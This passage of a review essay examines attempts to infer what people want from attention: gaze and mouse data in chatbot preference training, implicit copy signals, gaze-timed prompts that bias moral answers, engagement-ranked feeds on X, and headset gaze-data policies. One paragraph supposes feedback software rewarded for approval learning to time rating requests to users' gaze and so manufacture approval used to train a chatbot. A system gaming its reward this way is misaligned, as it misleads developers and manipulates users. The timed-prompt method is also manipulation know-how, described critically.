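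Developers could use this to give hesitant picks less weight or to get a second opinion on them. That seems more promising than using gaze to predict the pick, because it allows for the pick being wrong. But the researchers again checked gaze against a stated answer, this time about confidence. Showing people the same pair some weeks later would be a more independent check. If those who had switched back and forth most were also the most likely to change their minds, gaze would have revealed an instability that wasn't visible in the first pick. The test would still miss someone who is confidently and consistently wrong about what matters to her.

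Reading data can also show what a choice was based on. Some workers in Chang and colleagues' study barely read the answers they judged. If a worker stops halfway through an answer and then prefers it, training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the whole answer, including any false claim in the half she didn't read. A record of how far she read would let developers give credit only to the part she had a chance to judge, even if the record revealed nothing about her values.

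Chatbots trained on the mouse-based predictions improved more than those trained on the workers' actual picks, even though the predictions disagreed with the picks 37% of the time. This is another hint that attention adds something. Perhaps the mouse movements preserved information that careless picks had lost. The confidence weights might instead explain the difference. The text-based predictions also had weights and brought little improvement, but they were barely better than guesses, so their weights may have been uninformative. Chang and colleagues could separate these explanations by training on the real picks and weighting each one by the confidence of the mouse-based prediction. Even if mouse movements carry extra information, GPT-4.1-mini measured the improvement by scoring qualities such as accuracy and clarity, so the improvement may have little to do with what the workers value.

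The remaining argument is that implicit feedback covers the many users who never rate anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer, which companies can already log. A copy is a fairly clear sign of approval, but the absence of one is ambiguous. People often copy a useful fact and rarely copy a pleasant conversation. In the paper's model, a user copies an answer only if she likes it, which has probability $p$, and is also inclined to act, which has probability $t$. If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it anyway is

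$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its conversational ones. If they copy half of the factual answers they like, they also like 43% of the factual answers they don't copy. If they copy only 5% of the conversational answers they like, they also like 59% of the conversational answers they don't copy. A developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would teach the chatbot to be worse at conversation.

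Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, and prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But only the product $pt$ can be estimated from the log of copies, so separating $p$ from $t$ requires an outside assumption. For example, the log would look the same if users liked 60% of answers and copied half of those, or if they liked 30% and copied all of those.

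The experiments could not test that assumption on real users. Wang and colleagues took datasets of explicit ratings, treated the ratings as the true preferences, simulated which ones would lead to a copy, and measured how well their method recovered the ratings. This is a reasonable way to check the mathematics, and they probably had no other way to know the right answer. But because it assumes the ratings are what users really wanted, it can't show whether the behaviour of people who never rate anything would reveal something different.

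## Steering moral answers by timing the question to the eyes

The chatbot experiments recorded people's attention and analysed it afterwards. Software that tracks a reader's eyes can also respond immediately, for example by choosing when to ask a question. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) timed questions this way to push people's moral answers towards an option a computer had picked at random.

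### The timing rule

Participants at University College London listened to 63 moral statements, such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable". After each one, two answers appeared side by side, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The researchers told participants the answers would stay on screen for a short, random time. Then the answers vanished and a prompt to choose appeared.

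In the first experiment, the prompt came as soon as a participant had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. The 20 participants chose the longer-viewed answer 59.6% of the time. As with snacks, this could just mean that people look more at what they favour.

The second experiment repeated the first with 20 new people, except for the timing of the prompt. Before each question, the computer secretly picked one of the two answers as the target. It prompted participants to choose once they had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for 250. Participants saw no arguments and looked wherever they liked, yet they chose the target 58.2% of the time. They were also slightly more confident when they chose it.

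In a third experiment, 21 people could answer before the prompt, and they did in about a fifth of trials. In trials where the prompt set the timing, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. They rated the issues' importance at 4.9 out of 7 on average, so indifference is unlikely to explain the result. In interviews after each experiment, nobody reported noticing a link between their eyes and the prompt.

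Because the computer picked the target at random, participants' own opinions should have favoured it half the time, and anything above 50% would be due to the timing. But this holds only if the researchers count every trial.

### The trials that timed out

If a participant hadn't met the gaze condition after three seconds, the prompt appeared anyway. Pärnamets and colleagues left these trials out of their main analysis, which removed 15.8% of trials in the second experiment. In some, the eye tracker had lost the participant's gaze, but in others the participant had looked at only one answer.

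Someone who is sure that murder is never justifiable will probably read that answer, glance at the other and look back. If "never justifiable" is the target, she meets the condition and her answer counts as evidence for the effect. If the other answer is the target, she may never look at it for 750 milliseconds, in which case the analysis excludes her trial.

Suppose the prompt influences nobody. The target is the answer a participant already prefers in half of the trials, and she meets the condition in 90% of those. In the other half, she meets it only 60% of the time. Among the trials that remain, she chooses the target in

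$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

So dropping the timed-out trials could alone produce a larger effect than the 58.2% that Pärnamets and colleagues found. When they counted all trials, the figure fell to 53.8% in the second experiment and 53.3% in the third. Both are still significantly above 50%, but more than half of the effect in the second experiment came from leaving trials out.

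The problem is even clearer in a replication, *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020), which used the same rule with 56 American students. The students answered moral questions and non-moral ones, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for both kinds of question.

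| | Moral questions | Non-moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that timed out | 23.59% | 64.87% |
| Target chosen when gaze triggered the prompt | 62.67% | 65.67% |
| Target chosen when the trial timed out | 20.18% | 40.16% |
| Target chosen in all trials | 52.3% | 49% |

Weighting each figure by its share of the trials gives, for the moral questions,

$$0.7641 \times 62.67\% + 0.2359 \times 20.18\% \approx 52.6\%$$

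and for the non-moral ones,

$$0.3513 \times 65.67\% + 0.6487 \times 40.16\% \approx 49.1\%$$

The first result is slightly above the reported 52.3%, probably because the researchers averaged each participant's answers first. The prompt had no effect on the non-moral questions, but anyone who looked only at the triggered trials would conclude that it worked better on those questions than on the moral ones.

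### Mixed results on moral questions

Newell and Le Pelley raised this objection in 2018, after running their own version of the experiment. Falandays and Spivey report that in that version, the prompt biased some perceptual judgements, but its effect on moral answers disappeared when the analysis included timed-out trials. Newell and Le Pelley concluded that such subtle manipulations of gaze can't influence moral reasoning.

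Falandays and Spivey suspected the questions were the problem. Newell and Le Pelley had reused the London statements with people from a different culture, who may have held firmer opinions about them. For their own replication, Falandays and Spivey therefore piloted new and reworded questions and kept 36 that split students between 40–60 and 60–40. The 52.3% comes from these questions and is significantly above 50% on a simple test, but not in an analysis that allows for differences between participants and between questions (p = 0.087).

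The pilot also measured disagreement between students, not indecision within each student. A class could split evenly over whether murder is ever justifiable even if every student was certain. The comparison with the non-moral questions doesn't settle the matter either, because their answer options were always "yes" and "no", so students didn't need to read both.

Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) added questions about helping others to both studies in *The Power of Attention*. One statement was about carrying a stranger's grocery bags, and participants could answer "Only if I have time" or "I would usually help". In the first study, the 116 participants could answer before the prompt. Falandays and colleagues report that they did so in 38% of trials and timed out in another 19%, so gaze triggered the prompt in only 43%. In those trials, participants favoured the target on moral questions but not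 on questions about helping. Neither result is easy to interpret, because more than half of the trials are missing.

The second study, with 100 people, avoided the problem. The answers appeared and disappeared in a pattern that copied an earlier participant's gaze, and the target was the answer that participant had chosen. The researchers didn't have to drop any trials. People chose the target 53% of the time on moral questions, and the manipulation again had no effect on questions about helping. Across all questions, it changed choices by 1.19%. Ghaffari and Fiedler estimate that attention guided from outside accounts for at most 11.32% of the link between attention and choice.

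People may be harder to sway about helping because they already have a settled idea of how they treat strangers. They may also want to give the kinder answer regardless of what they have just looked at. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does give a reason not to extend the moral result to everything people value.

### The critics find an effect on gambles

In November 2026, the two critics, Le Pelley and Newell, reported a small effect of their own in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*. They asked 217 students to choose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. After each choice, the program made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better, so the offers moved towards the point where that student had no preference. The target was the safe option in one series of trials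 and the risky option in another. Le Pelley and Newell kept the trials that timed out.

Students treated a guaranteed 100 points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 when the prompt was timed to favour the safe option, and to a 50% chance of 266 when it was timed to favour the risky one. A person who cared only about the average payoff would need 200, so the change in timing reduced the extra reward students wanted for taking the risk from 83 points to 66.

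This design has two advantages over the moral experiments. It finds the point at which each person is undecided, instead of assuming that a divided group consists of undecided people. It also makes it unlikely that students chose the only option they had managed to read, a concern when the prompt can come after only a quarter of a second on one of the answers. When one offer was clearly better, students picked it more than 95% of the time, so they must usually have read both.

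The gambling result makes a small effect on moral answers more believable, but it doesn't establish one. Counting all trials, the results of the moral experiments range from no effect to about 54%.

### A changed preference or a well-timed interruption

There are two main explanations for why the timing would matter. One is that looking at an answer makes it more attractive, much as it does for snacks in the aDDM. The other is that people waver and look at whichever answer they are leaning towards, so the prompt comes while they are leaning towards the target.

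Pärnamets and colleagues concluded that gaze influences moral decisions. But their participants controlled their own gaze, and the experiment varied only when the question came. The results can therefore show that the timing of the question affects the answer, but not that looking at an option changed anyone's decision.

Falandays and colleagues give an everyday example of a badly timed question. A woman has given up veal, her favourite dish, on moral grounds. At a restaurant, she looks back and forth between the veal and the chicken. The waiter happens to arrive when she has been looking at the veal for about a second, and she orders it. If the waiter had come a moment later, she might have ordered the chicken. The timing could affect her order without changing how much she wanted the veal or how much she objected to it.

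People may also have already decided and be looking at their choice, as Zylberberg and colleagues propose for snacks. If this fully explained the effect, the prompt would only record existing decisions, and people would choose the target in 50% of all trials. The share of target choices drops steeply when researchers include timed-out trials, which suggests that many participants had a preference before the prompt. Only the few percentage points that remain above 50% need one of the other explanations.

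Le Pelley and Newell's gaze data rule out one version of the first explanation, in which looking at an option longer makes it more attractive. The timing rule sets a minimum for each option but no maximum, so a person can look at the other option for more than a second before returning to the target. Tavares and colleagues noted the same about their own version of the rule, which used 800 and 200 milliseconds. In Le Pelley and Newell's triggered trials, students spent about equal time looking at the two options, but their last look was at the target about 96% of the time. The last look was the stronger predictor of moral answers in the original experiments.

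That pattern still fits both explanations. A last look could show which way someone is leaning, or, as Le Pelley and Newell suggest, people may keep gathering evidence for the last option they saw even after it has left the screen.

Researchers can separate the explanations better by controlling what people attend to. In Ghaffari and Fiedler's second study, the display followed a stranger's gaze, so it could not reflect the participant's own wavering. It still moved moral answers by about three points, which favours the view that looking has some influence.

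Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, provide more evidence that attention can make an option seem more valuable. They drew attention to one of two patches of flickering dots by briefly showing a red dot beside it. Some participants earned money according to the number of dots in the patch they chose, while others had to judge which patch had more on average. If attention affected only how many dots people saw, it should have swayed both groups equally, but it swayed the first group more. The groups also received different feedback (one random draw or the true average), which may explain part of the difference.

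To test whether looking had changed people's moral opinions, the researchers could ask them again a week later, at a moment unrelated to their gaze. The new answers might still lean towards the old target if opinions had changed, but the lean should disappear if the prompt had only caught a passing inclination. Some people, though, would repeat an answer just because they remembered giving it. Le Pelley and Newell found that the effect could reverse from one trial to the next as the target changed, so the prompt wasn't altering students' general attitude to risk.

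### Why only near-even choices move

On either explanation, the prompt should have little effect on a firm opinion. If the prompt works by catching the moment when a person leans towards an answer, it can't work on someone who never leans that way. If looking at an answer adds to its appeal, it has to add enough to make that answer more appealing than the one the person already favours.

Falandays and colleagues show this with a version of the aDDM in which an answer counts for half as much while a person isn't looking at it. If both answers are worth 0.5 to her, looking at one moves the evidence towards it at a rate proportional to

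$$0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

If one is worth 0.2 and the other 0.8, looking at the worse answer gives

$$0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.2$$

The negative sign means the evidence still moves towards the better answer while she looks at the worse one. In this model, looking at an answer moves the evidence towards it only if she values it more than half as much as the other.

The simulated people with lopsided preferences also timed out in 76% of trials, compared with 41% for those with even preferences, because they seldom looked at the worse answer for long enough. Across all trials, they chose the target 52.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those with even preferences. The difference was smaller in Falandays and Spivey's earlier version of the simulation (55.5% and 57.8%), so its size depends on how the model simulates eye movements.

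Experiments suggest the same. In *Can longer gaze duration determine risky investment decisions?*, Wang and Liu (2021) had 42 people choose between gambles with different odds and amounts. They chose the target 52.5% of the time when the gambles had similar average payoffs, but 50.0% when the payoffs were further apart. Wang and Liu also describe Newell and Le Pelley's perceptual task, in which people judged which of two pictures had more dots. The prompt swayed people in that task only when the numbers of dots were almost equal.

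However, a choice has to be close for the timing to matter, and difficulty alone isn't enough. In Wang and Liu's experiment, the effect appeared when the payoffs were easy to calculate but not when the arithmetic was harder. Perhaps people who are still calculating don't yet lean toward either option when the prompt arrives.

Because timing affects only close choices, it is a weak tool for overriding firm beliefs. But people who are torn may have no ranking of the options for a choice to reveal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued about preferences in general. When the prompt comes could then help determine which preference is recorded. Small shifts can also change a collective result. If 1,000 people were as easily swayed as Falandays and Spivey's students, about 523 would give an answer when it was the target and 477 when it wasn't, enough to reverse a majority.

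### When the same system reads the eyes and asks the question

The two explanations call for different safeguards. If looking changes preferences, a company can influence people without an eye tracker by making one answer larger or showing it last. The attention data would then partly reflect the company's design, and the choices might too. Randomizing the layout would stop it from favouring any one answer on average, and an outside inspector could find the bias by studying the screen.

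If the prompt catches people while they waver, the company needs to track their gaze in real time and control when it asks. It could record the answer it wanted without changing the person's opinion. The screen would look neutral, so an inspector would have to compare the timing of the questions with the gaze records. Letting people answer when they are ready, and change their answers later, would remove most of the company's control.

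Such a system could arise without anyone designing it. For example, a chatbot company might let software learn when to ask users whether they liked an answer, and reward the software for favourable replies. If the software could track users' gaze, it could learn to ask when they were looking at the part they liked. The company would then train its chatbot on approval that the timing had helped to produce.

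Changing how a computer mouse responds can also influence answers. Falandays and colleagues made the pointer move at 45% of its normal speed when participants moved it away from the target. This had a small but significant effect on their choices, and the effect was similar on questions that hadn't been selected for an even split. Unlike the gaze rule, which affects only people who look at both answers for long enough, an altered mouse affects every trial.

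It seems fair to call the timed prompt manipulation because the computer selects the moment according to the answer it is meant to produce. Every question has to come at some moment and every layout puts something first, but the waiter didn't time his question to sell a particular dish. The timed prompt also gives people nothing to consider. Civai, Capraro and Polonio found that people who saw a victim's payoff, which they wouldn't have looked at by themselves, changed how they responded to an injustice. Showing the payoff also redirects attention, but it gives people a fact they can weigh and reject, which they can't do with timing they haven't noticed.

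Pärnamets and colleagues suggest that wearable eye trackers could one day time "interventions on consumers" as they shop. Daniel Richardson, one of the researchers, put it more kindly in a Lund University statement, saying that phones that follow small changes in behaviour could help people reach decisions. The same method could help the woman in the restaurant keep a commitment she had made, if she set her phone to take her order while she was looking at the chicken, or exploit her hesitation, if the restaurant set it to wait until she looked at the veal.

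## Feeds ranked by viewing time

Social media feeds are the largest attempt to infer what people want from what holds their attention. Like the timed prompt, a feed responds to attention while the person is still looking, but it doesn't need an eye tracker because the app can time how long each post stays on screen. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day on Twitter (now X) and each read only a few hundred, so software has to choose which posts they see. The companies sell advertising and want people to keep using the app. That goal is too general to determine which post to show next, so the companies predict how each user will react to each post and rank posts by those predictions.

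### How X scores a post

X has published more of its system than other large platforms have. Documentation from X (2026) describes how its "For You" feed collects recent posts from accounts a user follows, along with posts from strangers that software picks out as similar to what she has engaged with. A model based on Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then takes her history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts what she would do with each post. The predictions include liking it, replying, sharing it, dwelling on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The post's score is a weighted sum:

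$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action}_k)$$

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the published code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each predicted second of viewing has a weight of only 0.004.

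Viewing time can still matter a lot. Suppose the model predicts that a user will look at a post for 20 seconds, with a 4% chance that she likes it and a 1% chance that she replies. If the seconds enter the sum unscaled, viewing adds 0.08 to the score, the possible reply adds 0.05 and the possible like 0.02. Nearly everyone who sees a post spends some time on it, but few people like it or reply. How much each behaviour influences the feed therefore depends on the predictions as well as the weights, and only X knows what the predictions typically are.

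Outsiders also can't easily check the system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 places where it depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released, concentrated in the parts that filter and rank posts. The August release supplied the weights, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

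### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported its tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

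A feed can be angry simply because its owner follows angry people. Comparing the ranked tweets with the newest ones shows what the ranking added to the owner's choice of whom to follow.

| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The author expressed anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
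| The author was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The tweet made them feel worse about the other side | +0.17 |
| They wanted tweets like it | +0.06 |
| They wanted tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement than when the newest come first. But participants preferred the ranked tweets only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, they should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets.

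Both differences are small, and participants had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. Some may also have tired of the questions. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The findings about tone are better supported, because GPT-4's labels for the tweets showed the same overall pattern.

One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each person's 20 or so tweets by their answers and keeping the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feeds, almost entirely because they left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feeds, and participants' feelings about the two sides did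 not differ significantly between the two kinds of feed.

This complicates the idea that engagement ranking exploits impulses people would reject if they stopped to think. Some people may still want to read attacks on their opponents after thinking about it. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to the user's own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own side may be more deliberate in politics than in race or religion.

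The simulation was limited, though, because about half of the tweets came from the engagement ranking, which may have left few polite tweets from opponents to choose. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feeds became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But that version no longer relies only on what users want, because the researchers decided that hostility was bad.

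### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People can spend a long time on things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

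Their model divides a viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item in the feed, the impulsive self carries her straight on to the next with probability $p$. Only when it doesn't can her reflective self decide whether to leave. The reflective self, meanwhile, remains interested after each item with probability $q$. If she opens the app at all, the average number of items she watches is

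$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $1/(1-q)$ is the number of items she wants to watch, and $p/(1-p)$ is the number she watches after she has had enough.

Suppose she opens the app only to see a video from her sister, so $q = 0$. Her sessions average 10 items if impulse keeps her going after each item with probability 0.9, and 2 items if that probability is 0.5. The formula doesn't include what the items are worth to her, so she could have enjoyed a session of a given length or found it dull.

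Her net benefit depends on what the items are worth and on what else she could be doing:

$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The average value of an item she wants is $v$, and $W$ is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time it takes to watch one item. If her sister's video is worth 12 and $W$ is 1, her net benefit is 10 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 2 when $p$ is 0.9. In the second case, she watches five times as much for a fifth of the benefit. A company that judges the feed by session length would still choose the version where $p$ is 0.9.

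The company could make the feed even harder to put down. When $p$ reaches 11/12, her sessions average 12 items and her net benefit is zero. Beyond that point, her reflective self would stop opening the app. The company would see her viewing time rise steadily until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can vary only impulse, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the viewer with no net benefit.

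Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If impulse plays no part and she remains interested with probability 0.9, she also watches 10 items on average, and she wants all of them. The company can't tell this case apart from the earlier one by session length. This problem arises even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company is trying to make its users happy, because the company wrongly assumes that people watch only what they want.

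The company could ask a small sample of users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, impulse is probably keeping users watching after they have lost interest. The company could then rely less on viewing time for that kind of content.

The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences. This fits the smoker who regrets each relapse. It fits less well when someone tells a survey that she wants fewer comedy clips because she thinks she ought to, though she enjoys them and never regrets the time. The mathematics can't show which of her two selves is right about what she values. The basic model also assumes that content comes from a fixed mixture, whereas real feeds learn from what people do.

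### When the feed learns from what it has shown

A user can linger only on posts that the feed shows her, so the company's data about her attention partly reflect what it chose to show her. If she stops to argue under a post she detests, the system may predict that she will reply to similar posts and show her more of them. The system can learn to capture her attention this way even if no one intends to upset her.

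In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a loop. They asked 715 American X users about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and security. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

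Participants' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted. The algorithm tended to promote posts about conformity, security and tradition and to demote posts about caring. The correlation with promoted content was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

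Epstein and colleagues then compared people's stated values with their likes, reposts and replies. Likes and reposts matched the values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the average correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to disagree, and the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the algorithm may have treated arguments as a sign of interest. X's August 2026 weights reduce that multiple from 27 to 10.

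The evidence for this explanation is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement. If that share holds for the 961 actions in the analysis, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues also say that the loop still needs an experimental test.

The loop may also affect people who write posts. If angry posts reach more readers, writers have a reason to write angrier posts, and even a feed of the newest posts would become angrier. Readers also follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the ranking partly shapes whom they follow. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit could have missed both effects because it captured a single moment.

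It is less clear whether feeds change what people care about. The experiments with coloured circles make it plausible that a feed could train attention, but slowing someone by 15 milliseconds is a much smaller effect than changing her interests. The experiments on feeds have mostly measured political attitudes.

Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment in which Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. They found no significant effect on these users' dislike of the other political side over up to three months. But everyone else kept the ranked feed, so people writing posts had the same incentives as before. In another Facebook experiment, by Nyhan and colleagues, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes.

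The best evidence that a ranked feed has a lasting effect comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. This may help explain why removing a ranking has so little effect in experiments.

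A changed opinion about a current issue isn't necessarily a changed value, and some of the change could be ordinary persuasion. But the result is still a problem for anyone who treats a person's attention as fixed. If a feed makes someone more interested in a subject, its predictions that she will look at posts about it become more accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the interest was already there or the feed created it.

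### The case for engagement data, and some repairs

Companies still have good reasons to use engagement. It costs almost nothing to collect, nearly every user supplies it, and it covers far more posts than any survey could. It is also hard for an individual user to fake. Someone who wants to appear serious can say in a survey that she wants more documentaries, but to fake her viewing time she would have to play them. Faking engagement in bulk is easier, because one person can run thousands of automated accounts. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because what people say they want may not predict what they do.

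Epstein and colleagues' results support part of this defence, because likes and reposts tracked people's stated values about as well as their choice of accounts did. Their comparison left out viewing time, which takes even less deliberation than a like. A company could therefore keep using engagement but give more weight to the kinds that fit people's values.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, doubt that new weights would be enough. They rebuilt the 2023 version of X's algorithm and simulated the spread of tweets about the 2024 election. Changing the weights barely reduced the exposure advantage of tweets that linked to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. The algorithm adds up weighted predictions, so a post that nobody is likely to discuss can still score highly if the model predicts enough likes. Li and Gao propose reducing a post's score unless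 the model also predicts enough replies and quotations, which they class as thoughtful because people have to read and write something. In the simulation, this moved exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing engagement.

However, of the kinds of engagement in Epstein and colleagues' data, replies fitted people's values worst. Writing an insult takes more effort than liking a post, but it isn't more thoughtful. The two results are compatible, because Li and Gao measured the reliability of sources, while Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with users' values. The proposed rule might reduce misinformation but also show people more posts they want to argue with.

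Many platforms already survey some users about individual posts, train a model to predict the answers and include the predictions in the ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using a service. Rankings still rely mostly on engagement, partly because survey answers are scarce. A company that earns money from viewing time also has little reason to adopt a ranking that reduces it, unless the surveys help retain users who would otherwise quit.

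User controls, such as a "not interested" button, let people correct the feed themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that Twitter's 2023 formula gave such feedback a high weight, so a user could improve her feed by spending a little time giving feedback, but it calls for clearer controls. Other research that Milli and colleagues cite found that people often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even with controls. People also have to remember to press the button while they are scrolling impulsively.

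A more ambitious fix would be to let users declare their values and then rank posts by those values. Software like Epstein and colleagues' could label the posts, although they used it only to measure feeds. The labels describe the values a post expresses, which may not match what a user wants to read. Someone who values caring might rather read about a cruel policy than see another post about kindness. Developers would also have to check that ranking by declared values doesn't hide posts from the other political side, as ranking by people's answers did in Milli and colleagues' simulation.

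Removing some content may do a company little harm. Milli and colleagues describe an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved posts hostile to political opponents further down people's feeds. This did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts, but a company would also want to know how it affected viewing time.

### Action on addictive design

Regulators in the European Union have concentrated on features that keep people scrolling. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that, in the Commission's view, TikTok's infinite scroll rewards users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover.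 TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

In July, the Commission made a similar accusation against Meta, also in preliminary findings. Associated Press' *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive* (2026) describes a demand that the company disable features such as infinite scrolling. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, also lists autoplay and reports a possible fine of up to 12 billion dollars.

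Infinite scroll and autoplay correspond closely to $p$ in the two-selves model, because both bring up the next item before the viewer has decided whether she wants it. Removing them would give her reflective self more chances to leave. The model also implies that the benefit would be large for a feed whose content people find hard to put down and small for one they can easily leave. A company could make up for the lost autoplay by choosing more tempting videos.

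Bekavac and Mayer explain that the Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling users. A feed of the newest posts is the obvious candidate, since it infers nothing from attention beyond the user's choice of whom to follow. In the Twitter audit, participants preferred that kind of feed for political tweets, but overall liked it slightly less than the ranked feed.

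## Eye-tracking devices, what gaze reveals and what the law protects

A headset that tracks eye movements can detect whether a person is looking at a post and which part she looks at, which a feed can't do by timing how long the post stays on the screen. On the Apple Vision Pro, the wearer presses a button by looking at it and tapping her fingers together. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), small lights project invisible patterns onto each eye, and infrared cameras record them so that the headset can calculate where she is looking.

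### What apps receive

Apple says it neither collects this eye input nor shares it with apps or websites. An app can detect which button the wearer pressed, but not what she looked at first. When a button lights up under her gaze, the headset's own software draws the highlight, and the app can't detect it. Apple's reason, as quoted by AppleInsider, is that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process".

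This policy also blocks some good uses. In *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, a developer asked for gaze positions for Dasher, a program that lets people with severe motor impairments type with their eyes alone. An Apple engineer replied that gaze isn't available outside the system and suggested tracking the head instead.

Apple has made one exception, for streaming. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a developer called WhisperTheWolf asked for gaze data so that a computer could save work by sending a sharp picture only of the area the wearer is looking at. In visionOS 27, the headset's latest operating system, streaming software that Apple has reviewed can receive approximate gaze positions. The wearer has to agree at the start of each session, and the game doesn't get the data. In *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming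 app*, another developer asked for summaries such as how long the wearer looked at a region, which are much like the dwell times that researchers collected in the snack and money-sharing experiments. Apple answered that eye input was for streaming only.

Other headsets give apps more, according to a comparison by Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *EyeSpy*.

| Headset | Gaze data that apps can receive |
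|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | Only the item selected, apart from the streaming exception |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Coarse or fine gaze, each with its own permission |
| Meta Quest Pro | Continuous gaze positions, with permission |
| Varjo XR-4 | Continuous gaze positions, depending on the system's settings |

Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) explains that the Quest Pro analyses images of the wearer's eyes on the headset itself and then deletes them. Apps receive an estimate of where the wearer is looking. That estimate can also go to Meta's servers, for example to animate an avatar, and crash logs may contain recent gaze data. Meta tells wearers that it doesn't control how other companies' apps use, store or share their gaze data. Google's *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025), the documentation for the system behind the coarse and fine permissions, only recommends that apps ask again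 before storing or transferring gaze data.

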